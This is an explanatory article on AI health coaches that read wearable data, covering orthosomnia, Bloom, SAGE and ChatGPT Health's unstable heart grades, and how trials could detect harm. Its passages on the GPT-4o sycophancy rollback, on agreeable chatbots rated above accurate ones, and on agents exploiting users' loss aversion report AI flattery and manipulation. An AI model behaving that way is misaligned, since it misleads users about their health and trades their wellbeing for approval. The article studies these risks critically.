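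Complaints like these can't show how often the advice is bad. But it does matter that the coach can be turned off and Google's sleep score can't, because someone upset by their score can get rid of the explanation but not the number.

General-purpose chatbots now read tracker data too. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 7 January 2026 that users could connect ChatGPT to health apps, wearables and electronic medical records. Anthropic released a similar feature for its chatbot, Claude, a few days later.

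An example from Google researchers shows how a coach can add weight to a doubtful number. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a research system, which they stress isn't a product. Its three parts all use the Gemini language model. One analyses the person's data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches. In their example, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The system replies that their deep sleep is 12.7%, below a recommended 20–25%, and that their readiness score averages 48.9, when the ideal is 70 to 100. It then asks about their bedtime and whether they wake up feeling rested.

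That last question is a good one, but it comes after the bad news, which gives the user a reason to remember feeling tired. Wrist devices also measure deep sleep poorly. If this user's tracker missed as large a share of it as the Fitbit in the Chinese insomnia study, their real figure would be about 20%, and half of their "biggest problem" would disappear. Other trackers overestimate deep sleep, so the real figure could also be lower than the one reported, but the reply mentions neither possibility.

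Some AI coaches put much less pressure on users to meet targets. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app from Stanford University whose chatbot, Beebo, is designed to avoid general goals such as a daily step count. Beebo and the user agree on a weekly plan, such as a 20-minute walk on three mornings, and Beebo suggests easing the plan if it looks too ambitious. The app still has a target of sorts, because a flower on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the plan.

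In *SAGE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) name orthosomnia as a risk of sleep tracking. They designed their sleep agent to stay silent deliberately, sending an alert only when it detects a serious sleep debt or a large change, such as more than 30% from the average of the past seven days. For someone who averages seven hours, that would mean a night below 4 hours 54 minutes or above 9 hours 6 minutes. But they have tested the system only on 90 invented questions, so nobody knows whether the silence reduces worry. A worried person can also still ask it about last night as often as they like.

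Some AI coach designs therefore press people to act on numbers, while others mostly do not. A product team can check its own coach by reading the messages it sends the morning after a user sleeps badly.

### An F for heart health

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), his column as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that ChatGPT gave him an F when he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. He "freaked out and went for a run", then sent the report to his doctor, who told him that his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the assessment "baseless".

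ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can be 13% too low on average, so a true value of 40 would appear as about 35. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude suggested the test that Fowler's doctor ordered for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that a watch can't measure.

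The grade also changed without any change in Fowler's heart. It rose to a D when he added his medical records, and moved between an F and a B when he repeated the question. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B−. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the swings, but said it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release.

Unstable grades could do more damage to someone with health anxiety than they did to Fowler. If one answer in five is an F, a person who asks every morning has a 79% chance of getting at least one F in a given week. They will also get some good grades, so asking again will often bring relief and give them a reason to keep asking. The woman who took 916 ECGs was in a similar position, except that her watch could only label her heart rhythm, not give her a failing grade.

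Fowler was one person using an early version, and he asked for a grade, so his case can't establish how often ChatGPT alarms people. Newer models may also be steadier. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts his experience with that of Amy Gleason, a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease. Fowler liked using ChatGPT for narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. The chatbots refused to estimate when he would die, so companies can evidently get them to decline a question. It would also be good for them to decline to give a letter grade based mainly on watch data.

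### What a coach can make worse

People mostly choose when to look at a tracker, but an AI coach also sends them messages. Beebo sends one every morning, every evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity, so someone with four planned activities a week gets 18 messages. Bloom's users mostly liked these messages, although some found them repetitive. For someone already preoccupied with a score, each message is another reason to think about it.

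A coach also has more personal authority than a graph because it has the person's data, remembers what they said last week and answers in fluent sentences. One Bloom user compared Beebo's guidance to that of their physical therapist and speech therapist. People may give the same trust to a coach whose advice is wrong.

Developers could make coaches more persuasive on purpose. Heydari and colleagues suggest that future agents might adapt to each user's psychology, using accountability and loss aversion (the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain) with people who respond to them. A logging streak that resets to zero already uses loss aversion. People with orthosomnia would probably respond strongly to such methods, and an agent that learned from their behaviour would use those methods more.

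A chatbot can also reassure someone about their resting heart rate at three in the morning, when a human coach would be unavailable. Clinicians who treat health anxiety usually try to reduce reassurance-seeking, because the relief wears off and the person has to ask again. The habit may therefore get worse even if each of the chatbot's replies is kind and accurate.

People with Bloom's AI coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people who had a version without the language model. Their average use was still modest, falling from about seven minutes on the first day to about two and a half on the last. Jörke and colleagues reasonably interpret the extra time as engagement, but warn that a friendly chatbot could also foster emotional attachment or over-reliance. An average of a few minutes doesn't rule out compulsive use by a small number of people.

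### What a coach can put right

Unlike a display, a coach can also ask a worried person about a new baby or a late shift before it comments on a short night's sleep, and it can change what a number means to them. One Bloom user, who began the study believing they weren't doing enough, came to see digging holes in the garden as exercise. Another stopped minding bad days because there would be another day.

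A coach can also talk someone out of a goal. After a successful first week, a Bloom user wanted to add strength training, and the app suggested staying at three days. The user said this helped them realise they "didn't have to turn into a workout fanatic". *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) gives an example from a chatbot for university students. When a student admitted to setting unrealistic goals, the coach replied that adjusting goals was totally normal, whereas a watch with an eight-hour sleep target would have kept showing a shortfall.

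Some users want to be pushed harder. One Bloom user complained that the AI was talking them out of doing the work, and another said that any trainer worth their fee would push more. If a company responds by making its coach pushier, it will please these two users but may remove what helped the others.

Noticing distress is harder. Before Bloom sends one of Beebo's messages, filters check it for five kinds of harm, including harm related to body image and eating disorders, and motivation based on guilt or lack of self-worth. In a test on examples by ten outside researchers, the filters caught 96% of the harmful messages. A second program then rewrote the harmful messages, and fewer than 1% still counted as harmful. The second figure is less reliable because the filters themselves judged the rewritten messages and would miss the same problems again.

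The larger limitation is that the filters judge one message at a time. "Would you like to try going to bed a little earlier?" is a harmless question. But if a coach asks it every week for two months and the person agrees every time, each message could pass the filters while the person ends up lying in bed at half past eight. Catching this requires looking at the pattern over weeks and asking how the person is doing.

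The people who most need these protections are also often missing from the research. The student chatbot study admitted only people who scored below 15 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The Bloom study enrolled people with low or moderate activity levels, which would tend to exclude compulsive exercisers.

### What developers tune coaches for

Whether a coach offsets the harm depends partly on what its developers reward. They might tune it to improve a proxy, earn good ratings from users, keep people engaged or satisfy experts. Reports about Google's coach mostly describe what it does and how people react to it, not what Google tuned it to achieve, so research systems are a better guide to the options.

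*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) describes a coach built around a proxy called health age. The coach bases its plans on a model that projects how a person's wearable data would change if they changed their habits. The model learned from records of what people happened to do, so, as the paper acknowledges, its projections reflect associations that may not be causal. Clinicians and lifestyle coaches have judged the plans. The proposed next step is to follow users and measure whether they keep to the plans and whether their health age changes. A study that measured only these two things couldn't detect cases where a person follows the plan and gets a younger health age but feels no better, or feels worse.

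Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *SePA*, describe a coach that uses something closer to wellbeing. It predicts athletes' own ratings of their stress, soreness and injury risk. With enough data from an athlete, the model explained about half of the variation in stress. For athletes it had no data on, its predictions of stress and injury risk were worse than guessing the average. The coach therefore withholds these predictions until a user has rated enough days. This is sensible, because telling people they are stressed when they feel fine is close to what the sham experiments did on purpose.

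Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, had a large language model write sleep guidance for 1,500 Fitbit users, then trained much smaller models to imitate it. They relied on expert judgement to evaluate the system, with medical students rating the smallest model's advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. Automatic checks confirmed that the training guidance agreed with the Fitbit records, but guidance that repeats a Fitbit error would also pass. The students' ratings also don't measure whether people slept better in the weeks after receiving the advice.

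Tuning an AI model to user approval has already gone wrong on a large scale, though in a general chatbot, not a health coach. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it four days later, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including harmful ones.

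The cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, it weakened the influence of other rewards. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a comparison test liked it, and the company released it. This is the reward over-optimisation described earlier, in a product that millions of people were using.

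A health coach tuned this way would probably agree with a plan to go to bed at half past eight, because the user wants to hear that it's a good idea. OpenAI responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but satisfaction is still a proxy for health. The calorie-app user with a body mass index of 13.1, for example, might have kept giving the app a thumbs-up for months.

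Engagement is probably the worst of the four for someone with metric anxiety, because checking the app twenty times a day is a symptom of the anxiety but appears as loyalty in the usage figures.

### What studies of AI coaches have measured

Heydari and colleagues' evaluation involved over 7,000 ratings and about 1,100 hours of work by experts and ordinary users. In one part, 31 people each spent an hour and a half talking to different coaches about a health concern of their choice. They generally rated the specialised coach above plain Gemini with a simple instruction to be a helpful coach. About 84% of conversations with the specialised coach ended naturally, compared with 74% for plain Gemini. Although this is a difference of three conversations, Heydari and colleagues take it as a sign of higher engagement.

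The main comparison used simulated users. Gemini played 50 invented people, based on real health data, in conversations with the full system and two simpler ones. Twenty lay raters and five experts read the 150 conversations. The lay raters preferred the full system 49% of the time and the experts 80%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The gap suggests that a coach tuned to please users could differ from one tuned to satisfy experts. Neither group could judge whether the advice would leave anyone better off, since nobody followed it. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied long-term effects.

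The Bloom study is much more informative because people used the coach in their daily lives. Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 Apple Watch owners to use either the full app (26 people) or a version without the language model (28 people) for four weeks. Both versions included a weekly plan, reminders and the growing flower.

| Average change | With AI coach | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | +994 | +1,648 |
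| Belief that own activity is good for health (1–5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with physical activity (1–5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Satisfaction with mental health (1–5) | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Daily mood (1–5) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

People with the coach felt better about their activity but added fewer steps. Etkin found roughly the reverse, with more steps and less enjoyment. A company that judged the two versions by steps alone would have dropped the coach.

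All of these differences are uncertain. The gap in steps could easily be chance, and Jörke and colleagues didn't run significance tests on the survey answers because they had asked so many questions. The gap in satisfaction with mental health is small compared with how much individual answers varied. The trial had no anxiety scale and no measure of preoccupation with the data. Only 26 people used the coach, so if it harmed one user in fifty, there is a 59% chance that none of them would have been harmed. The trial is mild evidence that a gentle coach doesn't make the average person feel worse, and almost no evidence about rare harm.

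Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, looked for harm that an average might not show. Seven students talked to a coach over several days and rated 280 of its replies. The coach sometimes used a tool, such as a web search or a program to analyse the student's data. Ozolcer and Bae then estimated how other policies would have scored by giving more weight to replies in which the coach had acted as each policy would.

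Always using a tool had the best combined score, 0.30, compared with 0.04 for never using one. But it appeared to work less well for students with low health literacy (skill in finding and using health information online) and high self-confidence, whose estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower than if the coach had never used a tool. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that a policy can raise the average while harming a subgroup.

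This is an important possibility, but the study is weak evidence for it. The policy did better only on the combined score, which weights ratings and tool success differently for students with high and low health literacy. On the two unweighted measures, always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one, so whether the policy was better on average depends on the weights. The seven students were divided into four groups, so at least one group contained a single person. The study also didn't measure anxiety or wellbeing, so "harm" here means a lower estimated reward.

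Of the systems covered here that coach people toward better health numbers or habits, only Bloom has results on how its users felt:

| System | Who judged or used it | Main measures | Anxiety or wellbeing of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent (Heydari and colleagues) | 31 users for one session each, lay raters and experts | Ratings and preferences | Not measured |
| Bloom (Jörke and colleagues) | 54 users for four weeks | Activity, beliefs, app use | Mood and satisfaction with mental health, but not anxiety |
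| Tool-using coach (Ozolcer and Bae) | 7 students over several days | Ratings and tool success | Not measured |
| SePA (Ozolcer and Bae) | 4 experts | Ranking of advice | Not measured as a result of coaching |
| SAGE (Lee and colleagues) | 90 invented questions | Accuracy of answers | Not measured |
| Sleep guidance (Tan and colleagues) | Experts and medical students | Quality and safety of advice | Not measured |

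Bloom ran on GPT-4o and the Personal Health Agent on Gemini 2.0, both well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that frustrated Bloom's users, such as promising to fix a problem later with no way to do so, but better models don't fill the gap in the evidence.

### Charging the software for bothering people

Designers can build an offset into a coach by penalizing its interruptions. In 2022, Trella and colleagues designed a reward of this kind for an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. The reward increases when people brush well and decreases when the app sends prompts that are likely to burden them.

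Suppose the first reminder of an evening adds 10 minutes of sleep, the second adds 4 and the third adds 1. Software rewarded with one point per added minute will send all three. If it loses three points for each reminder, it will stop after two, because the third would gain one point and lose three.

The burden of reminders is hard to measure. If developers assume that burdened people ignore reminders, a penalty for sending them will protect those who find the app annoying. But a person with orthosomnia may open every reminder within seconds and do what it suggests. The software would record no sign of burden, and the people most at risk could end up getting the most reminders. A penalty per reminder also ignores the time someone spends worrying about the score between reminders.

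A fixed rule such as SAGE's is cruder but avoids this problem, since it doesn't send more alerts to people who respond to them. However, because it compares each night with the past week, it might miss a slow decline over several months. A better penalty would include something the person reports, such as dread at bedtime, so that the software loses points when its advice makes someone miserable, even if they follow it.

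### More harm than a tracker, or less

AI coaches will almost certainly harm some users, if only because they could have so many. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If the answers seriously upset one in 100,000 of them, that would be 2,300 people. But anyone deciding whether to release a coach also needs to know how common the harm is and whether a tracker alone would have caused as much, and none of these studies shows either.

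How far the tracker evidence applies to AI coaches probably depends on the person. Someone who underestimates their sleep might do better with a coach, which could plausibly help them interpret their data, as people were helped to do in the Australian insomnia trial. Mr. R might have benefited from a coach that questioned his eight-hour target, but would probably have done worse with one that accepted the target and planned his evenings around it.

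Ms. B, who believed her Fitbit over her clinicians, is a harder case. A chatbot telling someone like her to trust her body has less authority than a doctor with a sleep study, and it may show her the score in the same app. Reinterpretation seems most likely to work for people who are only mildly worried, so a coach could improve the average result while doing little for the susceptible subgroup.

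The best guess is that a gentle coach is no worse than a tracker for most people and may well be kinder. The evidence for this comes mainly from Bloom, whose designers avoided step goals, screened its messages for guilt-inducing language and let people change their plans freely. A company whose coach pursues a readiness score without any of these protections can't use Bloom's results as evidence that its product is safe.

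## Designing a trial that would catch the harm

A company whose AI coach pursues a sleep or readiness score would have to run its own trial to find out whether the coach harms anyone. Most trials so far could not have found the harm described in the case reports, because they excluded the people most at risk or ended after a few weeks. The company can avoid both mistakes only by planning for them before it recruits anyone.

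### Writing down the harm first

The team starts by writing down the proxy, the wellbeing outcome and the harm it expects. Suppose the product is an assistant that coaches people toward a higher sleep score. The proxy is the average score, and the wellbeing outcome is how well people say they sleep and how well they function during the day. The expected harm is that some users will go to bed before they are sleepy, lie awake, try harder to sleep and begin to dread the night.

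A trial has to measure the harm that the assistant is expected to cause. A glucose assistant, for example, might lead people to replace fruit and porridge with bacon. A sleep questionnaire wouldn't detect that change, so the trial would need food records and a cholesterol test. A trial of a calorie assistant would need an eating-disorder questionnaire.

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it in place of how patients feel, function or survive. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. These trials tend to be small and short, so they often reveal little about harm. Manyara and colleagues encourage researchers to measure the real outcome as well, and to tell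 participants that the trial relies on a surrogate. They found no published trial that had properly told participants this, so they adapted a quotation from a protocol as their example.

### Outcomes the assistant can't see

The team then needs measures that are neither given to the assistant nor used as its targets. All those in this table come from *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for the Australian insomnia trial, except the WHO-5, a short wellbeing questionnaire from the World Health Organization.

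| Outcome | Questionnaire | How a sleep coach could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Insomnia Severity Index (7 questions) | Early bedtimes leave people lying awake |
| Effort to sleep | Glasgow Sleep Effort Scale (7) | A target gives people something to try for |
| Anxiety | PROMIS Anxiety short form (7) | Low scores and reminders keep people worrying |
| Daytime function | PROMIS Sleep-Related Impairment short form (8) | People feel or become more tired |
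| General wellbeing | WHO-5 (5) | People give up their evenings |

That is 34 questions, which most people could answer once a month. The Bergen Orthosomnia Scale would be a reasonable addition.

The ISI isn't enough by itself. In the finished Australian trial, Spina and colleagues found that people who saw their sleep data ended with less insomnia than the comparison group but scored about one point higher for anxiety, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 3.5 points higher, so the difference could easily be chance, but the trial didn't rule out a small increase in anxiety. The protocol also listed sleep effort, the outcome closest to orthosomnia, but it is missing from the main results table.

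The questionnaire answers should go to a separate research team and never reach the assistant. Otherwise its developers could end up tuning it to improve the answers, making the questionnaire another target.

Users' ratings of the assistant can't replace these measures. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of the same chatbot, from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree with the user. In a separate test with a simulated user who kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most agreeable version 9%. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and the most agreeable version about the same as the ordinary one. These people were discussing policy or getting feedback on emails, so they may never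 have seen the errors, but a health coach's users often can't see its errors either.

People can also rate a chatbot highly without its improving their wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that tried to build a relationship with them, and others got a colder one. People found the warmer versions more likeable and more engaging, the latter by 7 points out of 100, and felt sadder when those conversations ended. But a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their emotional and social health. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality even though the flattery harmed their judgement.

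Whether people follow the advice doesn't measure benefit either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to discuss a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation, the problem group was no better off than the hobby group.

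The assistant's own sensor is no more suitable, because its score is what the assistant is trying to raise. A different brand of wristband wouldn't help, because it would probably also mistake lying still for sleep. The trial should still collect the score, but only as the proxy, because researchers can't detect divergence without it.

Scores can also bias self-reports. In the sham-feedback experiments, people with insomnia felt sleepier after an invented bad score. An assistant that raises scores could therefore lead its users to report better sleep than they otherwise would, which would hide some of the harm. Part of the reported improvement would be real, because someone who feels better after seeing an 84 does feel better. Still, the team can reduce the influence of any one score by using questionnaires that cover a longer period, such as the ISI, which covers two weeks, and by having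 people answer before that morning's score appears. It can also ask about events, such as cancelled plans, because a good score is less likely to affect those answers.

Interviews provide a further check. In the Australian trial, a researcher interviewed people at the end without knowing which group they were in. About 59% of the group that saw their data still had insomnia disorder, compared with 78% of the others. The interviewer still relied on what people said, but couldn't be swayed by knowing who had received the treatment.

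### What to compare the assistant with

Without a comparison group, an assistant can get credit for changes that would have happened anyway. In the Bloom study by Jörke and colleagues, the share of people getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with the AI coach, and from 41% to 71% with the version that had no language model. This suggests that much of the increase with the AI coach did not depend on the language model.

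A before-and-after study can also make a helpful app look harmful. If students become more miserable as exams approach, their wellbeing will fall even if the app makes the decline smaller. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial designed to tell whether a wellbeing chatbot improved American college students' wellbeing or only protected them against a decline.

The right comparison depends on what the company wants to know.

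| Comparison | The same for both groups | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or usual tracking | The tracker and its scores | Everything the assistant adds |
| Numbers shown or recorded but hidden | The tracker and the same coaching | Seeing the numbers |
| Assistant kept or withdrawn after six months | Months of past use | Continuing to use the assistant |

Comparing the assistant with usual tracking is the best way to inform the decision about whether to release it, because most buyers would otherwise have an ordinary tracker. But if the assistant does harm, this comparison can't show whether the plans, the reminders or the way it talks about the score caused that harm.

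Hiding the numbers from one group tests whether seeing them causes harm. The Australian researchers removed the sleep panel from the comparison group's Fitbit app but left the step count and exercise features in place. However, the groups' sessions with a trainee psychologist also differed, so a cleaner trial would give both groups the same coaching. If the coach is a language model, it can mention a score that the screen doesn't show, so the team would have to keep the numbers out of the conversation and then check the transcripts. Luettgau and colleagues used an AI grader for a similar check and found that 98.5% of conversations had stayed on the assigned topic.

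Their trial also shows that a comparison group may get more of the treatment than intended. The chatbot gave advice even when the subject was hobbies, and about 60% of people in that group reported following it.

In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone uses the assistant for several months, and then a random half lose it. This is the best of the three designs for studying a preoccupation that takes months to develop. If insomnia improves among the people who lost the assistant, the assistant was probably keeping it going. If insomnia gets worse, the assistant may have been helping, or people may have come to depend on it. To help separate these explanations, the team should repeat the questionnaire after two or three months, because one sent a few days after withdrawal could pick up sadness about losing the assistant. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness at the end of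 conversations rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

Withdrawal trials can miss harm in two ways. People upset by the assistant may have quit before the trial withdraws it from anyone. A habit the assistant caused, such as going to bed early, may also persist after the assistant is withdrawn, so the trial would show no change. A company that can afford only one trial should compare the assistant with usual tracking from the start, and run the trial long enough for harm to appear.

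### When a better score can stand in for better health

Companies will want to skip most of this and measure only the score. Medicine has a formal test for when that is safe, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed. According to *Informed decision‐making*, Prentice's idea was that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria, which for a sleep assistant would be:

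1. The assistant changes the wellbeing outcome.
2. The assistant changes the sleep score.
3. The wellbeing outcome depends on the sleep score.
4. Among people with the same sleep score, the wellbeing outcome doesn't depend on whether they had the assistant.

Nobody can check the first criterion without measuring wellbeing in a trial, so a company can't use the criteria to avoid ever running one.

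The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet because the score must capture the assistant's whole effect. Suppose, among people who end the trial with a score of 84, those with the assistant average 12 on the ISI and those without it average 9. The assistant may be affecting people in a way the score misses, such as making them dread bedtime. This comparison is only suggestive, since people who reach 84 without the assistant may have been better sleepers to begin with. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and a sleep score would be unlikely to meet it.

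A surrogate can also meet the criteria for one treatment but not for another. Even if the score tracked recovery perfectly in people having CBT-I, it might not track recovery in people whose assistant tells them to go to bed earlier.

When a surrogate fails badly, the result is the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a marker, the marker goes with better health, and the treatment still does harm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular rhythms in the heart's lower chambers. People with more of these irregular beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced them, so it won approval. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. (ACCORD, the trial of intensive glucose lowering, is a similar case.)

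Suppose that across the population, each extra point on the sleep score goes with an ISI score 0.1 points lower. A sleep assistant that raises the sleep score by 10 points should then lower the ISI score by 1 point. But if its reminders and early bedtimes also directly raise the ISI score by 2 points, insomnia worsens by a net 1 point even though the sleep score has risen by 10.

The paradox can also occur without a direct harm like this, if the assistant raises the score mostly in people who were already sleeping well while the few for whom the score matters get worse. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds how many people could be harmed while their surrogate looks favourable.

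The method in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) could help a company that updates its assistant every month and can't run a full trial each time, at least when the updates are small. It uses an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. It estimates how likely the paradox is in the new study if the relationship between surrogate and outcome has shifted by a limited amount. However, Hsiao, Tian and Parast tested the method on simulated data and two HIV trials, and a new language model with a different manner could shift the relationship by more than the limit used in the estimate.

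### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the assistant improves insomnia by 0.5 ISI points in 90% of users and worsens it by 4 points in the other 10%. Four points could take someone from 11, which counts as mild symptoms, to 15, which counts as moderate clinical insomnia. The average change is

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.05,

a tiny improvement. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, and would then report that the assistant works.

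To find the harm, the team has to look at the susceptible subgroup separately. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With a standard deviation of 5 and a difference of 4, n is about 25. The standard deviation in the Australian trial was nearer 4 after adjusting for where people started, so this estimate is slightly cautious.

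The 25 people in each group must all be susceptible users. If the team enrols whoever applies, only one in ten will be susceptible, so it will need about 250 people per group. Deliberately recruiting people with insomnia or high sleep effort would make the trial much smaller. The team should also randomise these people separately from the rest so that both groups get an equal share, as the Australian researchers did for people with milder and more severe insomnia. Recruiting vulnerable people requires more care, including regular contact with a clinician and a rule for taking someone off the assistant.

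The calculation assumes that the team can identify susceptible people, which nobody can yet do with much confidence. If only half the people it picks are susceptible, the average harm falls from 4 points to 1.75, and the number of participants needed per group rises from 25 to about 130. A mediocre screening questionnaire could therefore increase the required sample size more than any other part of the design.

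Showing that susceptible users respond differently from everyone else usually takes even more people, because the trial must estimate the effect on each kind of user and then the difference between the two effects. With equal numbers of both kinds, each group would need about 39 susceptible people and 39 others. An unselected trial with 250 people per group already includes plenty of users who aren't susceptible, so in this example it could make the comparison without recruiting more people. But that depends on the two effects differing by as much as 4.5 points. If they differed by 3 points, the trial would need about 485 people per group.

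A trial should also count the people who got worse, because an average can hide them. Luettgau and colleagues counted participants who crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or who got worse by at least 2 points on a very short questionnaire. About 6–8% did in every condition, including the one in which participants discussed hobbies. A company that finds that 7% of its users got worse therefore learns very little unless it also knows the rate among people without the assistant. Detecting a doubling from 7% to 14% would take about 300 people per group.

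### A rule for declaring divergence

If the team waits for the results before deciding what counts as harm, it will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds. It should publish a rule before the trial starts. One possible version is:

- **Divergence:** the sleep score is higher with the assistant, and the ISI is worse either overall or among susceptible users. The 95% confidence interval for each difference must exclude zero.
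- **No serious harm:** among susceptible users, the confidence interval excludes a worsening of 2 ISI points or more.
- **Inconclusive:** neither of these holds.

Two points is a judgement, chosen because it is about the size of the benefit in the Australian trial. A very precise trial could meet the first two conditions with a worsening that is real but small. If the ISI gets worse and the score doesn't rise, that is at least as good a reason to stop as divergence.

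The rule prevents a company from treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. With 25 susceptible people in each group, a trial that found no difference would have a confidence interval from about 2.8 points better to 2.8 points worse. A trial would need about 100 susceptible people per group to have a good chance of ruling out a 2-point worsening, or about 1,000 people per group if it didn't select for susceptibility. Showing that an assistant is safe for the people most at risk therefore takes about four times as many susceptible participants as detecting serious harm.

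The rule uses only the ISI to keep false alarms rare. Testing it overall and among susceptible users gives at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. If any of the five questionnaires could trigger the rule, that chance could exceed 20%. Worse scores on the other four should still count as warnings, particularly if several worsen together.

### People who leave, and harm that comes late

Dropout can make a harmful assistant look better. In the example, 90 of 100 users improve by 0.5 points and 10 worsen by 4. If half of the harmed users leave before the final questionnaire, the average improvement among those who remain rises from 0.05 to 0.26. If all ten leave, it rises to 0.5, and the final data include no one who was harmed.

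The best remedy is to keep people in the trial after they stop using the assistant, and to keep asking them how they are. The Australian trial paid participants partly for wearing the Fitbit every night, which is a sensible way to get complete data but also gives unhappy users a reason to carry on. A trial looking for harm should pay only for questionnaires, and ask everyone who quits why they did.

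Some answers will still be missing. Spina and colleagues estimated missing answers from their other information about each person, which works well if people who left would have answered like similar people who stayed. The team should repeat the analysis assuming that those who left the assistant group did several points worse, and check whether the conclusion holds. Missing answers were less of a concern for Luettgau and colleagues, because about 95% of their participants returned for the follow-up and the rates were similar in every condition.

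A trial's length is harder to fix because longer trials cost more money. But length matters because first impressions fade. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbot's lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Six months seems a reasonable minimum, with another questionnaire some time after the assistant is removed.

Early harm can also be temporary. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial by Enander and colleagues of an online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with one's appearance. Early on, 32% of the treated group reported mild problems such as greater anxiety, compared with 13% of a group given supportive therapy. By three months, the problems had cleared up for all but four people in the treated group. A single questionnaire in the second week would have made the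 treatment look worse than it was, so the team should record when each problem starts and ends.

### Asking about harm directly

Digital health trials rarely report harm, but this isn't good evidence that harm is rare. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events, meaning anything bad that happened to participants during the trial. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* looked at 23 completed trials. Of these, 16 mentioned adverse events somewhere, but only 6 reported them in the main results paper, the one most people read. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* covered 42 reviews and found no report of adverse effects in any of them.

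The trials that did report are mildly reassuring. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* found that about 6.7% of people given a mental health app deteriorated. This was not clearly different from the comparison groups and, if anything, was slightly lower. But the 6.7% figure comes from only 13 groups of app users, and teams that measure harm carefully may also build safer apps.

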